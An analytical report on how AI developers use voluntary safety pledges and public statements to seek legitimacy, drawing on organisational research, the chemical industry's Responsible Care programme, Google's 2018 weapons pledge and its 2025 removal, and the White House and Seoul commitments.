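Public statements are the easiest way to seek legitimacy, but they can backfire. *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* (Ashforth and Gibbs, 1990) distinguished substantive changes in what an organisation does from symbolic efforts to make its existing conduct look acceptable. Managers tend to prefer symbolic efforts, which take fewer resources and leave them more freedom. A well-regarded company can reassure the public with a short statement because few people doubt it. But when people doubt an organisation, it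 makes its strongest claims to those least inclined to believe them. Heavy-handed, evasive or exaggerated claims deepen the doubt, and the organisation responds with more of them in a vicious circle.

AI developers make many claims of this kind. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", collected the top 25 results for each company and removed irrelevant material. Two researchers developed the coding scheme together, and one then applied it to all the documents.

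The companies based their authority on technical expertise, ethical purpose and formal governance. OpenAI argued that it had to build the most advanced systems to guide their effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". By that argument, anyone who does not build such systems is poorly placed to direct those who do. OpenAI also named the members of its safety committee, including its own chief executive, and the former security officials the committee would consult. Anthropic cited its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google recommended self-regulation and joint regulation with government for the great majority of problems.

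De and colleagues found that in these texts the companies consistently treated responsibility differently from accountability. They described responsibility for future safety as shared with governments, researchers and users, but were vague about who would answer for harm that had already happened. They invited collaboration and asked that regulation be "surgical". Such language can keep a conflict from growing, since a critic who accepts the invitation takes on part of the responsibility but gains no power to enforce anything.

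The same documents contain exceptions. Google wrote that companies should not set the standards alone for some uses that could transform society, because doing so "would be undemocratic". The study covers only three companies' public writing up to July 2025 and depends on the researchers' interpretation. The researchers did not ask readers what they thought, so the study cannot test Ashforth and Gibbs's prediction that such claims arouse suspicion.

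### When companies' own rules become the legal standard

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens after objectors win passage of a law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by American employers but gave them little guidance on how to show that they complied. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman argued that employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures. These were visible signs of attention to the law, and managers could run them without changing hiring and promotion much.

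Edelman and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, examined 1,024 federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer fair treatment from the presence of an employer's compliance structures without asking whether they worked. This deference was most likely when the employees suing had little power. Edelman called the process legal endogeneity, because the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to control.

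In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) consider AI policy vulnerable to the same process. They cite the legal scholar Ari Waldman's account of privacy law, in which vague, procedural rules let companies' lawyers and compliance staff decide what the law means. Courts first mention a company's procedures, later treat them as relevant to compliance and finally accept them as compliance.

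AI developers can also influence laws before they are passed. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety techniques can steer legislators towards voluntary standards, regardless of how much protection the techniques provide. Their main example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Companies present these tests in their safety frameworks as rigorous enough to determine when stronger safeguards are due, but emphasise how new the science is when they discuss legislation. Anthropic's chief executive wrote about a California bill in 2024 that the newness of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The case for more research then supports further voluntary testing, and binding rules are delayed until the science matures.

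The two positions are compatible because a company can replace a bad test within weeks, while a legislature may need years. An immature method could therefore be suitable for a company's policy but not for a statute. The argument for waiting becomes suspect when nobody says how mature the tests must be before the wait ends. Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless, and they give little evidence that the argument has changed particular laws. Their closest example is open-source software, which Google asked the European Union in 2021 to exclude from its AI Act. The final act exempts open-source systems, with exceptions, but many others had also lobbied.

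California's Senate Bill 53 seems to support Edelman's account only in part. Legislators took a document that companies had invented and made it the legal requirement, which fits the account. But the law also makes that document binding on large developers, so the state can now enforce promises that companies could once break freely.

### Promises that bind their makers

Some management scholars think critics dismiss empty promises too quickly. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) argues that a gap between a company's words and its conduct can be a stage in improvement. When a company announces an ideal it has not reached, people can judge its conduct against that ideal. If companies could speak only of what they had already achieved, they would promise less and face less pressure to change.

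In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) described how a promise made for show might gradually become a real constraint, a process they called creeping commitment. They studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard on the social and environmental risks of large projects such as dams and pipelines, which a group of banks launched in 2003. A bank might adopt the principles to protect its reputation. Campaigners could then quote the principles back at the bank, staff hired to administer them had a reason to take them seriously, and managers who had praised them in public found it embarrassing to retreat. The evidence came mainly from how people talked about the standard, so it cannot establish how far the banks changed their lending.

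Research on governments suggests that promises constrain them only when someone holds them to those promises. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, compared state repression across countries from 1976 to 1999. Governments that ratified human rights treaties often did not improve, and some became more repressive, but countries with stronger links to international civil society did improve. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui concluded that many governments had signed for appearance's sake, but that activists could use the treaties' standards to pressure them.

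When a company announces a promise, observers cannot tell whether it will later bind the company or serve only to contain a conflict. The company's motives are a poor guide, because a promise made cynically can still lead to creeping commitment. Observers have to wait for the following kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Suggests containment | Suggests creeping commitment |
|---|---|---|
| First occasion when keeping the promise is expensive | The company reinterprets, postpones or rewrites it | The company accepts the cost |
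| Revisions over several years | Terms become looser or harder to check | Terms become more exact and harder to escape |
| Employees who invoke the promise | They lose the argument, or their influence | Managers change a decision |
| Outsiders who invoke it | They receive a statement | They obtain documents, a remedy or a ruling |
| Results compared with similar firms that made no promise | No better | Better, and increasingly so |

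Keeping a promise once, even at a sacrifice, is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company may do it for the publicity. Comparison with firms that made no promise is the most informative because it separates the effect of the promise from changes that were happening anyway, but it is also the hardest to make.

### The test in the chemical industry

The chemical industry offers the best such comparison. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that every member had to accept. For more than a decade the association did not require independent certification.

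King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. The plants belonged to some 1,500 firms, both members and non-members of the programme. King and Lenox took the toxic emissions that federal law required plants to report, weighted each chemical by how harmful it was, and compared each plant's total with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to participate. Emissions fell across the industry, but members improved no faster than non-members, and in some estimates they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that, without explicit penalties, poor performers could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it required.

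One objection is that members and non-members differed from the start, so later researchers tried to account for firms' reasons for joining. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme, a worse result than the original finding.

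The same two economists found the opposite effect on accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership of Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 per cent. The programme's overall record was therefore mixed. A plausible explanation is that an explosion is expensive for the firm, whereas routine emissions mostly harm its neighbours. If AI developers behave similarly, their safety frameworks should work better against model theft, which hurts the developer, than against harms spread thinly over the public.

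Nobody can yet run this test on AI developers. Most leading companies have published frameworks, so there are few without one to compare them with, and no law makes them all report the same measure of harm. The chemical studies depended on emissions figures that firms had to publish whether or not they had promised anything. Evidence about AI companies comes instead from interviews, economic theory and public disputes.

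### Inside technology companies

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies between February and July 2023. Many had established their procedures. At some companies, product teams had to complete an ethics review before release, and engineers saw measurements of fairness or toxicity alongside the usual business figures. The interviewees had much less success changing the products. They could usually identify and measure a problem, but fixing it might delay a launch or remove a feature, and the product team decided whether to do so.

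One scientist recalled that when the ethics team joined a major project three months before its launch, managers said, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had clear ethics guidelines and an established release procedure, so an outsider checking for those would have rated it well. The same scientist's team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product. The product team accepted the advice for other parts of the system but kept the disputed feature.

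Ethics staff had the most success when they could describe a problem as a legal risk, a product defect or a public relations crisis. A lawyer who said that regulation required a change could overrule reluctant executives. Other problems rarely received attention, particularly if fixing them would hurt the product. The result is the "minimum viable ethics" of the paper's title, a play on "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the most basic version of a product that a company can release.

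Some of the interviews nevertheless support the idea of creeping commitment. At one company, ethics reviews were optional at first, and staff went from team to team asking people to take part. Leaders later made the reviews compulsory. An emergency fix, introduced while the company feared bad publicity, could also become a permanent project.

The study covers business software and social media companies and predates most safety frameworks for advanced models. The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn, personal contacts and recommendations. They heard from ethics staff but not from the product managers who overruled them. Those managers might have described some of the refusals as reasonable judgements about uncertain harms.

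### Stopping at what buyers can see

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why a rational company might meet every visible requirement and still do too little about harm. In the model, a vendor chooses how open to be to auditing and how much to reduce the risk of harm. A customer then decides whether to buy the system and how closely to monitor it. If harm occurs, the regulator can penalise the vendor only when evidence exists, which is more likely if the vendor is more open or the customer monitors more closely.

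The customer buys if the vendor's openness meets a fixed minimum, such as a procurement standard. After buying, it monitors the vendor only as far as the evidence would help it win compensation or threaten to leave. The more it would cost to switch vendors, the weaker that threat and the less worthwhile the monitoring.

The vendor anticipates all this. It meets the minimum for openness exactly, because anything beyond that costs money, wins no more sales and makes punishment more likely. It then reduces harm up to the point where another unit of effort would cost more than it saved in expected penalties:

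*e* = (penalty ÷ cost of effort) × (*H* + Δ)

Here *H* is the vendor's exposure to penalties through its own openness and the customer's monitoring, and Δ is the extra exposure from independent audits that the vendor cannot obstruct. The vendor stops increasing *e* once it is large enough to remove the whole risk. Burnat and Davidson call it "proxy compliance" when the vendor meets the visible standard but reduces harm by less than would be best for society.

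In one worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing, and the best outcome for society is to eliminate it. The paperwork is identical in every case, but the vendor lowers the chance only to 0.37 when switching costs are high and there is no independent audit. Lower switching costs bring it down to 0.27, and adding a strong independent audit eliminates it. In this example, an audit less than half as strong would be enough even if switching costs stayed high.

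The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. Since the customer cares only whether the vendor reaches the minimum, a vendor could never gain business by being more open than the standard requires. The model has one vendor and one period, so the vendor has no rivals and no reputation to protect. Burnat and Davidson say that their numbers are illustrative. Researchers could check their most useful prediction, which is that as customers become more dependent on a vendor, its documentation should stay as good while its efforts to prevent harm decline. They also warn that an audit can become another symbolic measure if the auditor lacks independence or access.

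### Responses in 43 disputes

Pi and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how organisations respond once a dispute over AI becomes public. They found 87 candidate cases by searching a database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", and by adding cases from news reports and two academic studies. They kept disputes in which identifiable people made a concrete demand of an identifiable organisation, and stopped at 43, when further cases no longer added new categories. One researcher coded every case and two others each reviewed half. The three resolved disagreements about 12 cases by discussion. Most of these disagreements arose because a reviewer had found further sources.

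The coding produced six strategies. The counts come from the study's table of cases and add up to more than 43 because most organisations used more than one strategy.

| Response | Disputes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the system | 20 | Arkansas officials called an algorithm that cut home-care hours "much more objective" than human assessors |
| Avoid scrutiny | 16 | Idaho called its formula for disability care budgets a trade secret |
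| Deny responsibility | 15 | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
| Deny or play down harm | 15 | An executive at an eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
| Restrict who can challenge, or where | 9 | Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to a New York company |
| Concede a little, or delay | 5 or 6 | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring workers and continued the practice meanwhile |

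The last figure is probably too low. In their text, Pi and colleagues describe Arkansas as making concessions to individual patients while resisting wider reform, but their table does not code that case as a concession.

Several of the arguments in the table eventually failed, but challengers had to spend time and money contesting them. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate its customer, and a court rejected Clearview's claim about Illinois. In Idaho, people whose care budgets had been cut sued in 2012. They could not examine the formula because of the trade-secret claim, so they argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest its decisions. A 2017 settlement required the state to replace the formula. In March 2025 a court held the responsible department in contempt for its delays, and the replacement was still not finished in 2026.

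Challengers did obtain real changes. In the table, an organisation abandoned the disputed system or project in 16 cases, and six cases had only a symbolic outcome or none. Organisations gave way fastest when the harm was obvious, the culprit was clear and there was an easy alternative. Stanford's hospital, for instance, dropped a vaccine allocation algorithm within days of a protest by its doctors. Organisations resisted most when the harm lay in the future and the demand threatened their central interests. Both conditions apply to objections to the race for more powerful AI.

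Objections achieved much more when the forum hearing them had power over the company. European regulators fined Clearview repeatedly with little effect. Anthropic, sued in an American court over its use of pirated books, agreed in 2025 to a settlement of at least $1.5 billion that compensated authors and required it to destroy the pirated copies. The settlement covered only past conduct.

The numbers cannot show how often protest succeeds, because Pi and colleagues chose cases for variety, relied on public sources and included many disputes with welfare agencies, schools and police forces, which face different pressures than AI developers do. The table's timings can also mislead, since the 13 disputes it lists as resolved within a year include a hunger strike and an open letter that brought no concession. Above all, the method favours conflicts that an organisation failed to keep quiet. If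 managers calm a group of worried engineers with a private meeting and a new committee, and no journalist hears of it, the dispute never enters the sample.

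## Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons, 2018 to 2026

Google's engineers took their objection to Project Maven beyond a private meeting. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to sort through drone footage, and Google supplied AI that flagged images for people to review, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thousands of Google employees don't want to help Pentagon wage war* (2018). The same technology could have helped the military aim drone strikes. Global News reported that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, insisted that Google's work was not for that purpose.

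By early April 2018, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The New York Times, and the total later passed 4,000. They asked him to cancel Maven and to "draft, publicize and enforce" a policy against ever building "warfare technology". They warned that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*). Anticipating the argument that Microsoft and Amazon did similar work, they said this made the contract no less risky for Google (Common Dreams, 2018). More than a dozen people resigned. Asaro, a media scholar who campaigns against autonomous weapons, helped organise a supporting letter from academics.

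In early June, Google confirmed it would not renew the contract. Days later, Pichai published a set of AI Principles, AP reported.

### What the principles excluded

Google described the principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They consisted of seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that the company would not pursue. Google ruled out weapons, along with anything else built or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", technologies whose purpose contravened international law and human rights, and technologies likely to cause overall harm. Google would still proceed with technologies in the last category if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, but it made no such exception for weapons.

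| What staff asked for | What Google did in June 2018 |
|---|---|
| Cancel Maven | Declined to renew it, but let the existing contract run |
| Publish a clear policy | Published one |
| Enforce the policy | Left enforcement to its own managers |
| Never build "warfare technology" | Excluded weapons, but kept military work such as cybersecurity, training and recruitment |
| Bind contractors too | Did not mention them |

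The narrower wording may have permitted the contract that led to the pledge. Software that labels objects in drone footage does not have injury as its principal purpose, and Google could have argued that it does not "directly facilitate" injury either. Asaro nevertheless called the weapons promise "really strong". He was less impressed by the surveillance clause and asked who would dictate the norm, according to Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*.

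The pledge soon appeared to cost Google business. In October 2018, the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

### The council that lasted nine days

In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on difficult questions under the principles. The council could advise but not stop a project, which made it a case of what Selznick called formal cooptation. Its members included the head of a drone company and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the Heritage president because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after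 announcing it, and Business Standard lists it among the company's failed attempts to create proper oversight of its work.

A company can gain authority from outside advisers only among people who already respect them. A politically mixed council might have reassured Republicans in Washington, but Google's staff saw its membership as an insult. The episode also shows that staff could still make Google back down quickly in 2019, at least when doing so cost the company no revenue.

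### Police work and Project Nimbus

Staff had less success against contracts for ordinary computing services. In 2020 employees petitioned Google to stop selling to police forces. Google refused and said its email and cloud products would remain available to governments, including police departments, according to Fortune (2020). The principles gave some support to this answer, because reviewers applying them had to consider whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or a custom one.

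The following year Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. More than 90 Google workers signed an internal letter against it. The public version, reprinted in Wisconsin Muslim Journal, was anonymous because the signatories feared retaliation. Google maintained that Nimbus was "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" (Fortune, 2024).

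The contract terms Google accepted may have left it little power to act even if it had agreed with the objectors. In 2021 a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry said the contract barred the companies from denying service to particular government bodies. In 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that the companies could not restrict Israel's use of their products even if that use broke their terms of service.

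The protests grew during the war in Gaza, and Google began firing employees. In March 2024 it fired Eddie Hatfield, an engineer who had interrupted a public talk by a Google executive. Hatfield told TIME that the company wanted to make an example of him (*Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel*). In April it fired 28 more employees after sit-ins at two offices.

In May 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 per cent of the AI laboratory's staff, signed a letter calling for an end to military contracts. They argued that these contracts broke Google's own rules, according to TIME. DeepMind's founders had sold the company to Google in 2014 on the understanding that the military would never use its AI, but by then Google's cloud division was selling DeepMind's models to governments and their armed forces.

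### The exclusions disappear

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted all four exclusions. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) found in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that they had still been online on 30 January. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the new version in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI "within an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" (quoted in Computer Weekly). They argued that democracies should lead and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on AI that "supports national security" (Fortune, 2025).

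The revised principles kept the test of weighing benefits against risks. In 2018, Google had applied this test only to its vaguest exclusion, but now it applied the test to weapons. Alex Turner, a research scientist who later resigned, objects that such a test is not a principle, because nobody can violate a promise to decide case by case (Turner (2026), *Why I left Google DeepMind*).

Google announced the change only after making it, and staff had no chance to bargain over it. Their response grew over the following year. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) attributes a union drive among more than 1,000 DeepMind workers in London to widespread concern about the abandoned commitments. When Hassabis told staff in 2026 that the principles had not changed, Turner pointed out the deletion on an internal channel, where many colleagues expressed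 disappointment.

### The classified contract

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and the administration labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Google agreed in late April, amending an existing contract to put its Gemini models on classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

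The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reported that Google's agreement with the Pentagon gives the company no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The agreement states that nobody should use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), experts said this statement places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The lawyer Charlie Bullock added that Google must remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. Google called the arrangement a responsible way to support national security.

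More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to reject all classified work. They included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Press reports of the deal appeared within hours of the letter.

Turner had organised a petition from about 250 colleagues to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. Management could have overruled this body, but would have had to tell all AI staff that it had done so. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy officials, who had given no assessment of it by the time Google signed the contract. Turner could not see what executives said to one another, so his account is better evidence of what happened to the proposal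 than of why. Dean left Google that August, but Turner notes that no public information connects his departure to the contract.

Google's internal ethics review still had some effect in February 2026, when the company withdrew after such a review from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Reviewers can recognise a drone swarm as a weapon when the customer describes it, but they have much less to review under a classified contract that allows any lawful use, because the Pentagon does not have to tell Google what it does with the model.

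### From petitions to a union

By early May, 98 per cent of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind had voted to seek recognition, in a vote open only to members. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that the workers wanted Google to restore the 2018 pledge, stop supplying the American and Israeli militaries, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds.

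Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks. After those talks stalled, two unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot. A union officer complained that managers had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

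Winning a ballot would not give staff control over which contracts Google accepts. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that compulsory bargaining in Britain covers pay, hours and holiday, and that Google argues its choice of customers and technologies falls outside it. The right to refuse a project is closer to an ordinary working condition, so the union may have a better chance of obtaining it by agreement.

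Resignations won one concession from Google, on employment terms, but did not end its military contracts. Biddle's (2026) *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October over the Pentagon and Nimbus contracts. She and another departing researcher, Andreas Kirsch, then publicised a clause in British employment contracts that barred staff for life from criticising Google. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reports that within two weeks Google said it would not enforce the clause against departing staff and had dropped the lifelong restriction for new employees.

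### Weaker staff or a different world

One explanation for why Google dropped the pledge is that employees had lost bargaining power. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened staff and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. She also said that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. The drop in signatures is consistent with her account. About 1,000 people eventually signed the 2026 letter, a quarter of the 2018 total, although Google's workforce had roughly doubled.

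The dates fit less well, because Google rejected the police petition in 2020 and took on Nimbus in 2021, when technology companies were competing fiercely for engineers and before the industry's mass layoffs. DeepMind's researchers also remain hard to replace. Steinhorn, whose newsletter belongs to a worker-advocacy agency, reports that the laboratory has had no layoffs in years. Turner judged that Google would not care about losing 100 ordinary research engineers but would care about losing ten stars. On that view, a few senior people still had leverage, but most of them did not use it.

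The other explanation is that Google's beliefs or its political surroundings changed. The timing supports the political part, since Google removed the exclusions 15 days after Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Rivals including OpenAI and Anthropic had already moved into defence work. Google had begun returning to it earlier, winning a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in December 2022. But competition cannot fully explain the deletion, since Google had competitors in military work in 2018 and gave up Maven anyway. The punishment of Anthropic cannot explain it because it came a year later, though it gave Google a strong reason to accept the Pentagon's terms in 2026.

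A change of belief is harder to establish. Hassabis signed the same 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons as Dean, and seven years later he co-wrote the defence of Google's decision to delete its own weapons pledge. He may sincerely have concluded that democracies need military AI, but that conclusion also suited his employer's business, and it is impossible to tell from his public statements how much each motive mattered.

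Political and commercial changes best explain why Google wanted to abandon the pledge, but its employees' lack of power better explains why it faced so few consequences for doing so. The pledge lasted seven years partly because it rarely prevented a large sale, since Google could still sell general-purpose computing to almost anyone.

### What changed, and for which audiences

Google addressed the objection to Maven in 2018 by stopping work on that contract. It contained the wider conflict over military work but did not resolve it, because its managers wrote, interpreted and deleted the pledge's exclusions, and nobody else could enforce them. The classified contract then reduced even the managers' power to decide how the military uses Google's models.

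Google's 2018 decision pleased many employees and academics but left the Pentagon distrustful for years. In March 2026, officials still hesitated to rely on Google because they feared it might back out again, according to New York Times reporting that Turner quotes. Google's standing has since improved with the Pentagon but declined among part of DeepMind's staff. The company is far larger than in 2018, but it also has more to lose from a hostile government.

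In June 2026 Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed a resolution asking Google's parent company, Alphabet, to report on the risks of government use of its cloud and AI (Nolan 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). The resolution, which management opposed, received 6.03 per cent of the votes, according to PRI, an investor network. Alphabet's two founders hold about half of the voting power, so support among the other shareholders was roughly twice as high.

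## Pledges made to governments in 2023 and 2024

Leading developers made promises to the White House in 2023 and to the British and South Korean governments in 2024. None of these promises had legal force, but unlike Google's weapons pledge, which the company wrote and deleted on its own, they at least involved a second party that could complain if a company broke them.

### Eight promises to the White House

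In May 2023 President Joe Biden and Vice-President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July those four companies, with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, announced eight commitments, according to the fact sheet archived as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more firms signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

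In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies pledged to test major new models before release, share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also pledged to develop ways to mark AI-generated images and audio, publish a report on each significant new model, research harms such as bias, and build systems to help with problems such as climate change.

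Promises about particular models applied only to the most powerful ones. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company slightly behind the leader could have kept releasing models outside the pledge. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best.

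The administration consulted 20 foreign governments on the commitments. Consumer, labour and civil rights leaders met separately with Harris that month to discuss AI's risks, but the fact sheet mentions no role for them in drafting the text. Rost describes the pledges as an agreement between officials and executives, made without public deliberation or authority from Congress. O'Brien and Miller reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

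### After the change of administration

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Biden's officials planned an executive order and then legislation. Biden issued the order, but Donald Trump's administration rescinded it in January 2025. Nobody cancelled the pledges, so on their own terms they still apply. They do not specify whose regulations would replace them, and a company could argue that the European Union's AI Act or California's Senate Bill 53 already covers some of the same issues.

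Biden's White House, which had asked for the pledges, said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. It has since left office, and under Trump the United States withdrew from joint testing with other countries' AI safety institutes.

By early March 2025 Anthropic had deleted the White House commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the deletion, which Anthropic appears not to have announced, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Jack Clark, a co-founder, then said that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, as People of Color in Tech reported in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Outsiders will find it harder to hold a company to a promise that it no longer displays, even though the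 company can still keep it. In July 2026 the risk assessment section of Anthropic's transparency hub cited the Seoul commitments and an international code of conduct, but not the White House pledges.

### The promise made at Seoul

Britain and South Korea secured the next set of commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. The 16 original signatories included the main American developers, Zhipu in China, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Samsung in South Korea, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

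The central promise made in Seoul was stricter than anything in the White House text. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable and publish them in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. If it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies would also explain how governments and other outsiders took part, if at all, in assessing their models.

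Each company chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It could withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It could also change its approach to any of the numbered promises, including the promise to stop, if it published its reasons. The agreement had no end date and created no body to hear complaints.

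The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes executives, academics and policy researchers in support of the Seoul agreement, but no trade union or consumer group. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had reportedly not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the responsible ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

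The deadline prompted some companies to act. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from the French summit, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42. Other signatories missed the deadline. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, recorded that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had not published a framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

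### Scoring what companies disclose

Wang and colleagues assessed how well the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments could show that they had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four indicators, including whether the company empowered its trust and safety team. To score that point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

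Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, a total of 480 judgements, using evidence published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 and settled the rest with their co-authors. They accepted only evidence the companies themselves had published, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

A company therefore scored zero whenever it had not published enough evidence, even if it had done what it promised. The rule is demanding because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues defend it by arguing that the companies made their promises in public and could raise their own scores by disclosing more. They accept that full disclosure of security measures could help thieves. But at least one company had disclosed enough to satisfy each security indicator, so others could probably safely disclose more.

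In the published version of the study by Wang and colleagues, the 16 companies scored 52 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

Some of the high scores are not very informative. Companies averaged 92 per cent for marking AI-generated content partly because half of them made no models that produce images or audio, and so met the indicators automatically. All 16 received credit for joining a forum to share information because they belonged to the same government consortium. Membership is easy to verify, but a company can join a forum without sharing any information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

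The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues scored only signatories and had no comparison group like the one King and Lenox used. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. If so, the pledge mainly attracted companies that were already doing much of this work.

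### Grading the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research group SaferAI scored the content of developers' promises on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers. Seven had not committed to involving internal auditors. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification.

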